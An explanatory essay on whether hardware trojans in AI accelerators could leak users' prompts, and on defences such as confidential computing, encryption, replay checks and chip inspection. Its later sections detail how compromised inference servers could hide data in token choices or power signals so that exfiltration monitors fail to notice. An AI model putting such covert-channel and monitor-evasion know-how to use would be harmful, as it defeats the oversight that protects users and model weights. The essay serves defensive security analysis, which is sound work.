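Spies have stolen data from isolated networks before. In *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malicious software built for this purpose. All of them used USB drives, which employees carried between isolated and connected computers. ESET found no case, even a suspected one, of attackers using sound or electromagnetic signals instead. Researchers have shown many such signals working in laboratories, but spies seem to have preferred USB drives.

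A trojan confined to an accelerator can't write to a USB drive by itself. It would need malicious software on the server, and a spy with that software could usually take the prompts directly. An insider could also stand near the machines with a receiver to pick up the trojan's signal, but might be able to copy documents instead.

The trojan could also store text until the chip leaves the site. Two megabytes would hold about 940,000 tokens, enough for several long reports. The spy would then have to recover the chip after a repair or at the end of its life, and secure facilities often destroy such equipment. By then the text might be years old. A weapon design could still be useful at that age, but most diplomatic news would not be.

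### Would any rational service bother?

There is a strong case against using a chip trojan. Cheaper methods usually give a spy more text, sooner, with the user's name attached. A trojan also puts the country's whole chip industry at risk. As an illustration, if discovery would cost its chipmakers $100 billion in sales and the chance of discovery is 1% a year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Few collections of prompts would be worth that much.

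The NSA once made a similar argument about Crypto AG. When Friedman proposed buying the company in 1957, the agency thought it too risky and expected to break at least some of the new machines' messages anyway. It changed its mind in 1969, after France and West Germany had offered to buy the company and electronic encryption had begun to replace the machines the agency knew how to break. A chip trojan could also become more attractive if users moved to services that keep no text, or to models on their own hardware.

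Others may also bear the damage that an intelligence service causes. GPDel found that Switzerland suspended the general export licences of Crypto AG's successor companies shortly before journalists exposed the operation, apparently to avoid bad publicity. Crypto Museum cites a July 2020 newspaper report that one of them, a new company that took over Crypto AG's products, was about to lay off 83 of its 85 employees. It had played no part in the operation, and its Swedish owner may not have known about the CIA's involvement when he bought the business.

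This reply is weaker for the United States and Nvidia. Crypto AG was a small foreign company, and its collapse barely affected the American economy. A trojan traced to the US government could drive customers away from one of America's largest businesses. A state that tampers with another country's chips has less to lose, but it also has less access to the design. China would risk little of its own industry by planting a trojan in an Nvidia chip, but would find it very hard to do. It could alter Huawei's chips more easily, but discovery could ruin their sales abroad.

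A cautious intelligence service that still wanted hardware access could alter a few servers on their way to a chosen customer. NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe agents intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing hidden implants and repacking the boxes. Intercepting shipments puts far fewer customers at risk than a trojan in every chip. An added part or altered firmware would be enough, so even a service willing to tamper with AI servers has little need to change the accelerator's circuits.

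## Do encryption and confidential computing keep prompts safe from the chip itself?

Confidential computing encrypts data and isolates it from the server's operator. This works well against an administrator who tries to read prompts, but it does little against a trojan in the accelerator, because the accelerator needs the decrypted data to run the model. Some cryptographic methods hide the text even from the chip, but so far they slow language models down by a factor of tens of thousands.

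### What does GPU confidential computing protect?

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its H100 generation of GPUs and has published few details. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together how it works on the H100 from patents, driver code and experiments.

The GPU depends on a CPU with similar protection, such as Intel TDX. The customer's software runs on that CPU in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated virtual computer whose memory the CPU encrypts. The operator can start and stop this virtual machine but can't read its memory.

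When the GPU starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU then agree on a secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. To send a prompt, the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in ordinary memory, where the operator sees only ciphertext. The GPU collects it over the PCIe link, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region of its own memory. The answer returns the same way.

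A firewall keeps the rest of the server out of the GPU. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4 million addresses that normally give access to the GPU's control registers. With the protection off, 7.94% returned a nonzero value, and with it on, only 0.02% did. They also found small leaks, including some unencrypted information about the driver's commands and transfer times that could reveal something about the size of a transfer.

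The table shows where a trojan could still read the prompt.

| Where the prompt is | Its form with confidential computing on | Could a trojan there read it? |
|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted | No |
| CPU cores | Readable | Yes |
| Link from CPU to GPU | Encrypted | No |
| GPU memory | Readable on the H100, disputed for the newer Blackwell GPUs | Yes on the H100 |
| Links between GPUs | Encrypted on Blackwell, disputed for the H100 | Not on Blackwell |
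| GPU arithmetic circuits | Readable | Yes |

Published sources disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes memory encryption as one of the generation's improvements. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the memory of both generations as access-controlled but unencrypted, because encrypting every access would be too slow. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists prompts, activations and the KV cache as "protected" in GPU memory, which could mean encrypted or only access-controlled. If the GPU encrypts data before storing it, a trojan in the memory stacks gets only ciphertext, but a trojan in the GPU itself gets readable data whether or not the memory is encrypted.

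### Why can't the chip's signed report reveal a trojan?

Before sending any data, the customer's software requests a signed report from the GPU, a step called attestation. The manufacturer burns a unique secret key into tiny fuses on each GPU. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the report. According to Gu and colleagues, the report contains 64 records, each with a hash (a short fingerprint) of a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The customer's software checks that the signature leads back to Nvidia and that the hashes match Nvidia's list of approved values.

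This catches an imitation GPU that has no genuine key, and a genuine GPU with altered firmware. It doesn't catch a trojan added at the design stage or the foundry. The manufacturer would install a genuine key in the altered chip because the chip would look like any other. The firmware would be unchanged, so its hashes would match the approved list. The report's 64 records cover firmware and settings, and none would change if the chip had a few thousand extra logic units.

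*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) makes the general point that attestation alone can't guarantee the absence of backdoors. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) considers extending confidential computing to cover tampering in the chipmaker's supply chain, but calls this unlikely because it would require new designs. Nvidia's system doesn't try to stop someone from opening the package and probing the wires. Gu and colleagues explain that this is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. That difficulty doesn't protect against a trojan, which is already inside the chip.

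Attackers can also steal the keys that sign these reports. The commentary *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, on the blog Unmitigated Risk, describes TEE.Fail, a 2025 attack that extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems with a $1,000 device attached to the server's memory connection. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one without using a trojan.

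### What do private AI services promise?

Apple and Google both run AI services that are supposed to keep prompts private even from the companies themselves. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which also hides who is asking, deletes the user's data once it has sent the answer. Its servers lack the remote-access tools that administrators normally use. A user's device sends requests only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log.

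Apple also checks the hardware. It takes high-resolution images of the components in each of its own servers before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch, then inspects the server again when it reaches the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. The images could reveal an added part like the Ledger implant, but would probably miss a change inside a chip, where the wires are nanometres wide and lie under other layers. An independent auditor reports every quarter on how Apple sets up and verifies the servers, although Apple says these audits give no assurance about the AI services.

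On servers in Google's data centres, Apple uses at least two roots of trust from independent vendors to check the software on any component that could leak user data if compromised. Roots of trust are the built-in keys or chips that all the other checks depend on. An attacker who controls only one vendor's security chip therefore can't fake a clean report. But these checks cover only software, so they wouldn't detect a trojan in the GPU's arithmetic circuits.

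In June 2026 Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented a four-level scale for the security of cloud AI. The top level includes defences against compromised hardware supply chains, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). The measures Apple has described would make it harder to swap or alter individual servers, but none of them would obviously expose a trojan already in Nvidia's own design.

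Google's Private AI Compute service runs Gemini models on Google's own TPUs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that user data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google". Consultants from NCC Group, a security company Google hired, spent 100 working days reviewing the system. In their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that a single rogue employee would find it very hard to get at user data, but Google as a whole could. They added that the companies that design and build the chips can't give up the ability to take users' data, because they could always build in a hidden channel. They think users will have to trust the hardware vendor for the foreseeable future.

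Nvidia, by contrast, advertises that with its confidential computing "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' conversations. The protections, if they work, may stop a company that builds an AI service on Nvidia's chips from looking, but they don't stop the companies that design and make the chips.

These services have had software flaws too. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one in the program that sets up Apple's servers as they start. In Apple's test environment, a researcher used it to redirect a machine's operating data, including data about its AI requests, to an outside server, and earned a $150,000 reward. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 issues in a similar service from Meta, eight of them serious. One serious issue was that the service didn't make sure attestation reports were fresh, so a machine might pass with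 an old report. Researchers found these flaws because the companies let them examine the software, but outsiders can't examine the circuit designs of Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs in the same way.

### Recovering prompts from a protected processor

Isolation can fail even when the chip has no trojan. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues recovered prompts from a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX without breaking its encryption. Their attacker controls the host, the software that manages the server's virtual machines. TDX is meant to keep such an attacker out.

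The attack targets tokenization, in which the CPU looks up pieces of the prompt in a table to find their token numbers. Each entry has a fixed place in memory. The host can't read the entries, but it can find out which ones the virtual machine uses. TDX lets the host temporarily block a page of memory, a feature meant for tasks such as moving a virtual machine to another server. When the virtual machine tries to use a blocked page, it pauses and the host learns which page. The host then checks which parts of that page are in the processor's cache, which narrows the lookup to a 64-byte block. If "Hello" is in one block and "World" in another, the order in which the virtual machine uses the blocks reveals the phrase.

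The attacker first has to find out where the entries are by sending more than 4,000 prompts and watching which pages the software uses. This took about six hours for Llama 3.2, and the results remain valid until the software restarts. With those results, the host needs to watch a victim's prompt only once.

Hornetz and colleagues tested the attack on 500 one-sentence questions, using a small language model to clean up the recovered text. For Llama 3.2, the recovered text was 91.5% similar to the original on average, and the attack recovered 287 prompts perfectly. For Google's Gemma 3, the average similarity was 94.2%, with 316 prompts recovered perfectly. They also tested 500 invented personal profiles. The attack recovered complete credit card details from 79.2% of them with Llama and 93.6% with Gemma.

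The attacker needs the model's vocabulary but not its weights. Running the model on a GPU wouldn't protect the prompts, because tokenization normally stays on the CPU. The tests used a virtual machine with a single processor core and a program written for the experiment, so prompts would probably be harder to recover from a busy commercial server.

Intel doesn't claim that TDX stops this kind of side channel. Hornetz and colleagues built a replacement for the table that accesses memory in the same pattern for every token. Lookups became 52 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds per token, which is negligible compared with the model's running time. According to Google Cloud, Apple's servers at Google also use TDX. Apple adds a further safeguard by letting outsiders inspect the host's software and having devices verify it, which should make it harder to run a malicious host unnoticed.

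### Computing on encrypted prompts

With fully homomorphic encryption, the user's device encrypts the prompt and keeps the key. The server runs the model on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt. Even if a trojan in the server's GPU leaked everything the GPU processed, the attacker would learn nothing about the prompt or answer except perhaps their length.

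This works because the encryption preserves arithmetic. If E(a) and E(b) are encrypted numbers, the server can compute E(a + b) and E(a × b) from them without learning a or b. Language models also use functions such as exponentials, which the server has to replace with approximations built from additions and multiplications. In CKKS, the scheme most of these systems use, every ciphertext contains random noise. The noise grows with each multiplication, so the server regularly has to run a computationally intensive operation that makes the ciphertext usable again.

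The ciphertexts are very large. *Cachemir* (2026), a system that generates text with an encrypted KV cache, packs 32,768 numbers into two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each, and each coefficient can take up to 1,763 bits:

2 × 65,536 × 1,763 bits = 231 million bits, or about 29 megabytes.

The same numbers would fill 64 kilobytes at ordinary 16-bit precision, so encryption makes them about 440 times larger.

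*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) reports one of the latest speeds, for a system called Themis that ran a 128-token input through all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B on one H100. Themis was 4.51 times as fast as an earlier system, THOR, which took 1,651.9 seconds, so Themis needed about 366 seconds. Judging by its rated speed, an H100 can do the same work without encryption in roughly a hundredth of a second, which makes the encrypted version around 37,000 times slower. If every token took 366 seconds, a 400-token answer would take about 41 hours, although an encrypted KV cache should make later tokens faster.

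Spreading the work over several GPUs also helps, and *TurboFHE* (2026) automates this. In November 2026, the paper still described encrypted inference as needing a lot of computation and memory. At these speeds, encrypted inference could suit a short, extremely sensitive question that can wait, but not a chatbot or a coding agent that reads 100,000 tokens.

In 2021 the cryptographers Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that the exact numbers decrypted from CKKS ciphertexts contain traces of the encryption noise, and that someone who sees enough of these numbers alongside the ciphertexts can calculate the secret key. Users can prevent this by keeping the decrypted numbers private or adding fresh noise before sharing them. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't protect the user's own device, where a trojan would get both the prompt and the key in readable form.

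### Splitting a prompt between providers

Another method, multi-party computation, divides the work between providers that promise not to share data with each other. Suppose the secret number is 7 and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The user picks a random number, say 52, and sends it to one provider, then sends 55 to the other, because 52 + 55 = 107, which wraps around to 7. Each share alone is a random number. The providers can add two secret numbers by adding their shares separately, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two secrets, and a language model requires an enormous number of such multiplications.

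There are few recent speed measurements for large models. *FESC* (2026), a paper on private inference for long texts, cites PUMA, a system whose paper is titled as secure inference of LLaMA-7B "in five minutes", which is the time it takes to generate one token. An ordinary data-centre GPU generates a token with a model of this size in about a hundredth of a second, so PUMA is around 30,000 times slower, though it ran on CPUs. Anderson and colleagues considered both this method and homomorphic encryption infeasible for practical AI services.

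The method breaks if enough of the providers combine their shares. If they all bought the same model of GPU and its design contained a trojan, an attacker could collect the shares from each of them and add them up without their knowledge. To prevent this, providers would need chips from separate supply chains, and few of those exist.

Splitting the prompt would still make it much harder for a slow trojan to leak. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vector for one token has 8,192 numbers. If each share of a number takes 64 bits, the trojan has to leak 524,288 bits per token instead of 17. At 1 kbit/s, each token takes almost nine minutes, and the attacker also needs the matching share from the other provider.

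### Scrambling the activations

Scrambling tries to get a similar benefit at close to normal speed. The user's device turns the prompt into vectors and mixes the numbers in each vector h with a secret matrix M, producing hM. Someone the user trusts prepares matching weights, M⁻¹W, for the provider. The provider's chip multiplies the two:

(hM)(M⁻¹W) = hW

The M's cancel, so the chip gets the correct result without having h. But a model also applies functions to each number separately, and most mixing matrices would make the results of these steps wrong. Many schemes therefore only shuffle the numbers.

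Shuffling a hidden state changes the order of its numbers but not their values. If the hidden state is (0.3, 0.8, −0.5), the chip might have (−0.5, 0.3, 0.8). A thief with the model's public weights can compute the state for each candidate token, sort the numbers in both the candidate and stolen states by size, and look for a match. This is the same token-by-token guessing that recovers text from ordinary activations, with sorting added. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues reported in *Hidden No More* (2025) that a matching attack recovered prompts almost perfectly from several open models and still worked against various shuffling and noise defences.

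Scrambling adds little processing time. KV-Cloak, for example, adds less than 0.5% to the time it takes to process a prompt. But scrambling lacks the mathematical security proofs that homomorphic encryption and secret sharing have, and its main assumption, that attackers can't undo the mixing, has repeatedly proved false. A keyed shuffle might still stop a simple trojan that looks for particular token numbers, because the chip would no longer receive them, but it wouldn't stop a spy who can collect the activations and analyze them later.

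### Does it help to run the model yourself?

An organisation that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't have to trust a cloud operator. It decides who can enter the server room, which software runs and how long to keep conversations. It can also block the servers from contacting the internet, which removes the most convenient way for a trojan to send text out.

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, considers confidential computing too weak to stop a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It advises organisations that face this threat to avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they can't trust, and to use confidential computing as an extra layer on dedicated hardware. For highly sensitive data, it says they must also consider whether they can trust the whole hardware supply chain.

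The last point applies equally to hardware on the organisation's own premises. The GPU in its server room comes from the same design and factory as the one in the cloud, and would contain the same trojan. The organisation also loses some protection, because its prompts are no longer mixed with those of other customers.

An organisation that runs its model locally also gives up the leading commercial models, because their owners rarely let customers install them. Employees who find the local model too weak may paste their documents into a public chatbot instead, so running it locally protects the organisation only if the model is good enough for their work.

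### Removing names and secrets before sending

The simplest protection is to send less. A program on the user's computer can replace "Maria Keller" with "Person A" before sending the prompt, keep a list of replacements, and restore the name in the answer. The provider's chip never receives the name, so a trojan there can't leak it. The program costs almost nothing to run, works with any model and depends only on the user's own hardware.

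Replacing sensitive values before a prompt is sent works best for data with a fixed format. Card numbers and many access keys follow patterns that a simple program can recognise, and a model rarely needs the real value to do its job. AI agents are harder to protect because they read files and logs that nobody has checked, and they sometimes need a working key. The agent's software can keep the key on the user's computer and add it only when contacting the service that requires it, so the model receives only a placeholder.

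Names are harder to find than card numbers, and removing them often isn't enough to hide who someone is. A patient's message might still give a date of birth, a sex and an American postcode. With about 29,000 possible birth dates over 80 years, two sexes and roughly 33,000 residential postcodes, there are 1.9 billion combinations for about 340 million people, so most people have a combination that nobody else shares. A rare job, an unusual illness or a project name can also identify someone. A hashtag, for example, helped OpenAI trace the Chinese police operation.

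The text may also be sensitive no matter who wrote it. Replacing the company names in a merger agreement doesn't hide the price, and a trader could probably guess the companies from the industry and the size of the deal. If the price is removed too, the chatbot can't say whether it was fair.

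## Could a continuous leak be noticed or stopped?

A leak of 1 kbit/s is easy to miss because it would add less than 0.3% to the output of one of the LMSYS decode servers described earlier. But if the trojan runs for a year, the operator has 31.5 million seconds to notice it, and a deviation too small to see in one second can become obvious if it keeps recurring. Watching for longer also produces more false alarms. A test that gives a false alarm in one second out of a million would give about 32 a year on every server.

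### The square-root law

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) works out how much a sender can transmit without a watcher noticing. The sender hides a weak signal in random noise, and the watcher measures the channel to decide whether it contains only noise.

The watcher can raise a false alarm, with probability α, or miss a real transmission, with probability β. Someone who guesses without looking gets α + β = 1, so the watcher's advantage over guessing is 1 − (α + β). If the noise has power σ² and the signal adds power P, then after n uses of the channel

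advantage ≤ (P / 2σ²) × √(n/2)

Each use of the channel is one chance to send a number, for example by slightly changing a chip's power consumption. Over n uses, the sender has to reduce the signal power P in proportion to 1/√n to keep the detector's advantage over guessing below a fixed level. The amount of data sent is proportional to n × P, so it grows only as √n, and sending for four times as long transmits only twice the data. A sender who tries to transmit more than this will eventually be caught, or will have to use a signal too faint for the receiver to read.

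Suppose a trojan changes a chip's power use a million times a second, the receiver's readings are as noisy as the watcher's, and the attacker accepts giving the watcher an advantage of 0.1. The trojan can then send about 0.2 × √n bits in n changes. In a day, that is 60,000 bits, or three and a half prompts of 1,000 tokens. In a year, it is only 67 such prompts. A steady leak of 1 kbit/s would send about 27,500 times as much in a year, but a watcher who knew the noise exactly could detect it in about half a minute.

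This watcher has a much easier job than a real operator. The 1 kbit/s signal raises the noise power by only 0.14%, so the watcher has to know the normal level more precisely than that. A chip's power use changes far more whenever users send different requests. If every copy of the chip contains an always-on trojan, the operator can't measure the normal level, because every reading includes the leak. The law also limits only a sender whom somebody is watching, so the trojan can use the channel at full speed if nobody measures it.

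The proof also requires the sender and receiver to share a secret in advance. An attacker could store the secret in the chip, but the survey *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) reports that the secret's length generally has to grow with √n too. The sender and receiver don't need a secret if the receiver gets a clearer signal than the watcher does.

### When a hidden leak can run at a steady rate

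Earlier work found that the square-root law doesn't limit a sender when the watcher is unsure of the noise level, so the sender can transmit at a constant rate indefinitely. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and Zhou, 2016) points out that this analysis assumes the noise is always at the level where detection is hardest. A real sender can't count on that, so the constant rate doesn't guarantee any particular degree of secrecy.

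*From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) lists other conditions that allow a steady rate, including random interference from a friendly transmitter and a sender who knows the current state of the channel. A trojan in a shared accelerator might have something close to both, because other customers' requests constantly change the chip's power use and the trojan can observe the chip's workload before adding its own signal.

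The law also has an exception for some channels that carry a fixed set of symbols, which Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) identified in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*. Suppose a watcher's meter records only "high" or "low", and records "high" half the time when nobody is sending. A sender could switch between a state that produces "high" 80% of the time and one that produces it 20% of the time, using each equally often. The meter would still record "high" half the time, but a receiver who knows the code could get about 0.28 bits from each reading, indefinitely. ZivariFard and colleagues found that such exceptions become more common as the number of signals the sender can choose from grows relative to the number the watcher can distinguish. A crude meter therefore gives the operator less protection than the square-root law suggests.

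Timing is another exception. The 2019 survey describes how a sender can hide data at a steady rate in the delays of messages waiting in a queue, if the sender and receiver share a long enough secret. Chatbot answers also wait in queues, and users expect the timing of answers to vary.

### Why don't limits on outgoing traffic help much?

*Defending Against Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, reports that Anthropic has limited how much data can leave its systems in order to protect its model weights.

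Prompts are too small for this to work. A cap that stretches the 141 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 70B's weights over a year still lets through

141 × 10⁹ × 8 bits ÷ 31.5 million seconds = 36,000 bits per second,

or about two 1,000-token prompts every second. To hold a thief to one such prompt a day, the operator would have to set the cap at 0.2 bits per second. The weights would then take about 180,000 years to leave, but the server couldn't send its users even one word of an answer a minute.

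Limits on traffic still make the attacker's job harder. If the operator lets nothing out except answers to recorded requests, a trojan can't open a connection to the attacker's computer. It has to hide the data in the answers or their timing, or use a physical signal.

### Checking answers by replay

An operator can look for data hidden in answers by recomputing some of them on a trusted machine. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, designed to protect model weights. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr point out in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) that a compromised server could also leak private prompts by hiding them in answers.

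A language model can usually choose among several reasonable next words. Compromised software could use this freedom to encode data, for example by choosing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1, and the answer would still read normally. However, anyone with the seed used to generate the model's random choices can repeat them. Many systems add a random number derived from the seed to each token's score and choose the token with the highest total. The trusted machine repeats this calculation and checks whether the server sent the right token.

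Rounding complicates the comparison. If "big" has a total of 7.31 and "large" has 7.30, a tiny numerical difference between two machines can change which word wins. If "large" has only 5.10, rounding is very unlikely to explain why it was chosen. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how likely an honest server would be to produce each token, and flag tokens with low estimates.

The check takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the trusted machine already has the complete text and can process all the tokens in parallel, as in prefill. The machine also needs to check only a random sample of answers, as long as the attacker can't predict which ones will be chosen.

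The team tested four models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, on answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 real chatbot prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. At that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model from a data centre that sends out a terabyte of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. Even the lower rate would wrongly flag about two tokens a second on one of LMSYS's decode servers if the operator checked everything.

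A 200-fold slowdown may be enough to make stolen weights out of date, but not to protect prompts. If each token takes 17 bits, a leak limited to 0.5% of the output carries 0.085 bits per token. A server that generates 1,000 answer tokens a second could then leak 85 bits a second, which a day adds up to about 430 prompts of 1,000 tokens each. This is an upper limit, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real attacks to achieve much less.

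### Adding up weak evidence

A single token that differs from the replay is poor evidence of a leak, because honest servers produce such tokens too. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, between 41% and 87% of honest servers' answers contained at least one, depending on the model. They therefore designed a monitor that combines evidence across many answers.

The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by a number above 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding doesn't easily explain, and by a number of at most 1 otherwise. On honest traffic, the score doesn't tend to grow. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200, and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long it runs. This holds only if the prompts, model and serving software stay the same as when the team measured honest traffic, so the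 operator would have to recalibrate after any of them changed.

The team tested the monitor on two attacks. In the simpler one, the attacker doesn't know the seed and encodes data by choosing between tokens that the model rates almost equally. The monitor caught this attack every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. Based on the answer lengths in the experiment, roughly 130 to 740 bits would have leaked by then. In some cases, a 500-bit access key could therefore leak before the monitor raised an alarm.

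In the stronger attack, the attacker knows the seed and changes a token only when rounding could plausibly have changed it. Within 250 answers, the monitor always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, with a median of 85 answers, but never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token on Qwen3-30B-A3B, because that model produces many mismatches even without an attack. At 0.030 bits per token, a server generating 1,000 tokens a second could leak a 1,000-token prompt every nine minutes. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method doesn't protect small secrets.

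Removing the rounding differences would stop a leak from hiding among them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that popular serving software can produce exactly repeatable results without slowing down, if the auditor has the right information about how the original computation ran. Any mismatch would then be a reason to investigate.

### Which leaks would replay catch?

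Replay would catch a chip that put another customer's text into a spy's answer, if the trusted machine checked that answer, because the replayed answer would be completely different. But the spy might be one customer among very many. If one answer in a million contains stolen text, the operator has to check about 4.6 million random answers to have a 99% chance of picking at least one that does. The example server handles 13,500 requests a day, so even if the operator checked every answer, reaching that number would take 341 days.

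Replay can't detect a leak that leaves the answers correct. Such leaks include data sent through power use, magnetic fields, radio or the timing of answers, and text that a trojan stores until someone removes the chip. Rinberg and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has no side channels.

The trusted machine also has to be free of the trojan. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the check on an isolated system, possibly on CPUs, since the check can be slower than the main service. An accelerator of a different design would also work, but it might round numbers differently and so produce more harmless mismatches.

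The method also creates a privacy risk, because the operator needs a secure record of every prompt, answer and seed for the trusted machine to choose from. A spy might find this record easier to steal than anything inside a chip. A service like Apple's, which promises to delete prompts after answering them, couldn't keep such a record.

### Can photographs reveal a changed chip?

Inspectors can look for a trojan before installing the chip. The most direct method is to photograph its circuits and compare them with the design. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* on four real chips with progressively smaller features. One group secretly made ten small changes to each design file so that it no longer matched the chip. The other group ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed it with an electron microscope, and used software to search for the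 differences.

| Smallest feature size | Logic cells | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The three missed changes were all swaps of one standard cell (a small ready-made circuit) for another on the 28-nanometre chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells at this scale. The researchers expect a cleaner laboratory and better software to improve the results.

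The team photographed just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip, while a large modern accelerator measures around 800 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need almost three and a half years to photograph the accelerator. At the same cell density and error rate, the software would raise about 300,000 false alarms. Several microscopes could share the work, but the accelerator's features are also much smaller, which would make it harder.

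In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed the photographs. Their software found all 40 changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But even better software can't detect swaps between certain cells that do opposite things, because they look the same in the photographs. For example, one cell passes a signal on unchanged while its lookalike reverses it. The team used such swaps to design a backdoor for a small processor. The backdoor gives an attacker forbidden privileges, and this kind of inspection would not reveal it.

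Lookalike pairs were more common in the chips with smaller features. Designers can avoid using these cells, and Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on a chip's size or speed. More sensitive microscopes could also tell some of the pairs apart, but using them on an entire chip would be expensive.

Photography has two further limits. The inspectors compare the chip with its design file, so they miss a trojan that was already in the file. They also destroy the chips they inspect, so they can check only a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that a foundry might alter only some of a batch, in which case finding nothing in a few chips doesn't show that the rest are unaltered. If 1% of the chips contain a trojan, inspectors who destroy ten have less than a 10% chance of including an altered one. For a 99% chance, they would have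 to destroy about 460, which at $30,000 each would cost nearly $14 million.

### Electrical tests and checks while the chip runs

Electrical tests leave the chip intact. An inspector can measure its power use, timing or magnetic field and look for differences from other copies of the chip. The same 2022 paper used magnetic images to search for trojans, but in FPGAs standing in for manufactured chips.

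A small trojan changes a chip's power use very little. The language-model trojan described earlier raised estimated power use by 0.07%, whereas two trojan-free chips of the same design can differ by several percent. Comparing chips of the same design also can't reveal a trojan that all of them contain.

Designers can also add a circuit that checks for misbehaviour during normal use. Palumbo and Salvador (2025), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules*, built one that checks whether a processor is running the instructions in its program. It detected all the simulated attacks with no false alarms, and increased the amount of logic by less than 1%. But the processor was a small one for household devices, with about 15,000 lookup tables, and the simulated trojans made it run the wrong instructions. The circuit would not detect a trojan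 that copied text while the processor ran the right instructions.

### Can AI find trojans in a chip's design?

A trojan added at the design stage is easiest to find in the design code, before the chip is made. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses language models to decide whether a piece of code contains a trojan, what type it is, and which lines it occupies. Its purpose-built dataset contains more than 17,000 designs. The dataset covers four families of known trojans, so it can't show how well the method would find a new kind.

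*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot connected to a library of 28,221 articles on hardware security and to programs that simulate and analyse circuits. The chatbot scored 87.73% for "faithfulness", which measures how well its answers agree with the material it retrieved, not the share of trojans it finds.

The team tested the chatbot on one trojan, which leaked the key from an S-box, the part of an encryption circuit that replaces one byte with another. The chatbot identified the trojan, simulated it, and produced a mathematical proof that it leaked the key. A single success doesn't give a detection rate, and an S-box is tiny compared with an accelerator, which contains thousands of interacting blocks. A leak there might become visible only when a reviewer considers several blocks together.

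These experiments may understate what AI can do today. Saha and colleagues justify their specialised system partly by showing that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, made up a research tool. Current models are far more capable, and attackers can also use them to design trojans.

Getting access to a chip's design code may be harder than finding a trojan in it. Nvidia's and Google's customers don't have the code, and the companies themselves may not have it for blocks they license from others. A review also has to cover the design software, which could add a trojan after the code has been checked.

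Designers can make the finished layout harder to alter, for instance by leaving no spare room for extra circuits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the best-protected layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. The contest used much more modern technology than the photographed chips, but it didn't test defenses against a dishonest designer, because all the changes were made after the design was finished.

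### What can limit the harm from an undetected trojan?

An operator can buy accelerators from several suppliers so that one trojan doesn't expose everything. Suppose each supplier's design has a 5% chance of containing a trojan. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all requests run on compromised chips. With three suppliers sharing the work equally, the chance of at least one trojan rises to 14%, but each trojan would reach only a third of the requests. The average number of exposed requests stays the same, but it is less likely that every request is exposed. Using several suppliers also gives the operator a different kind of chip on which to replay answers.

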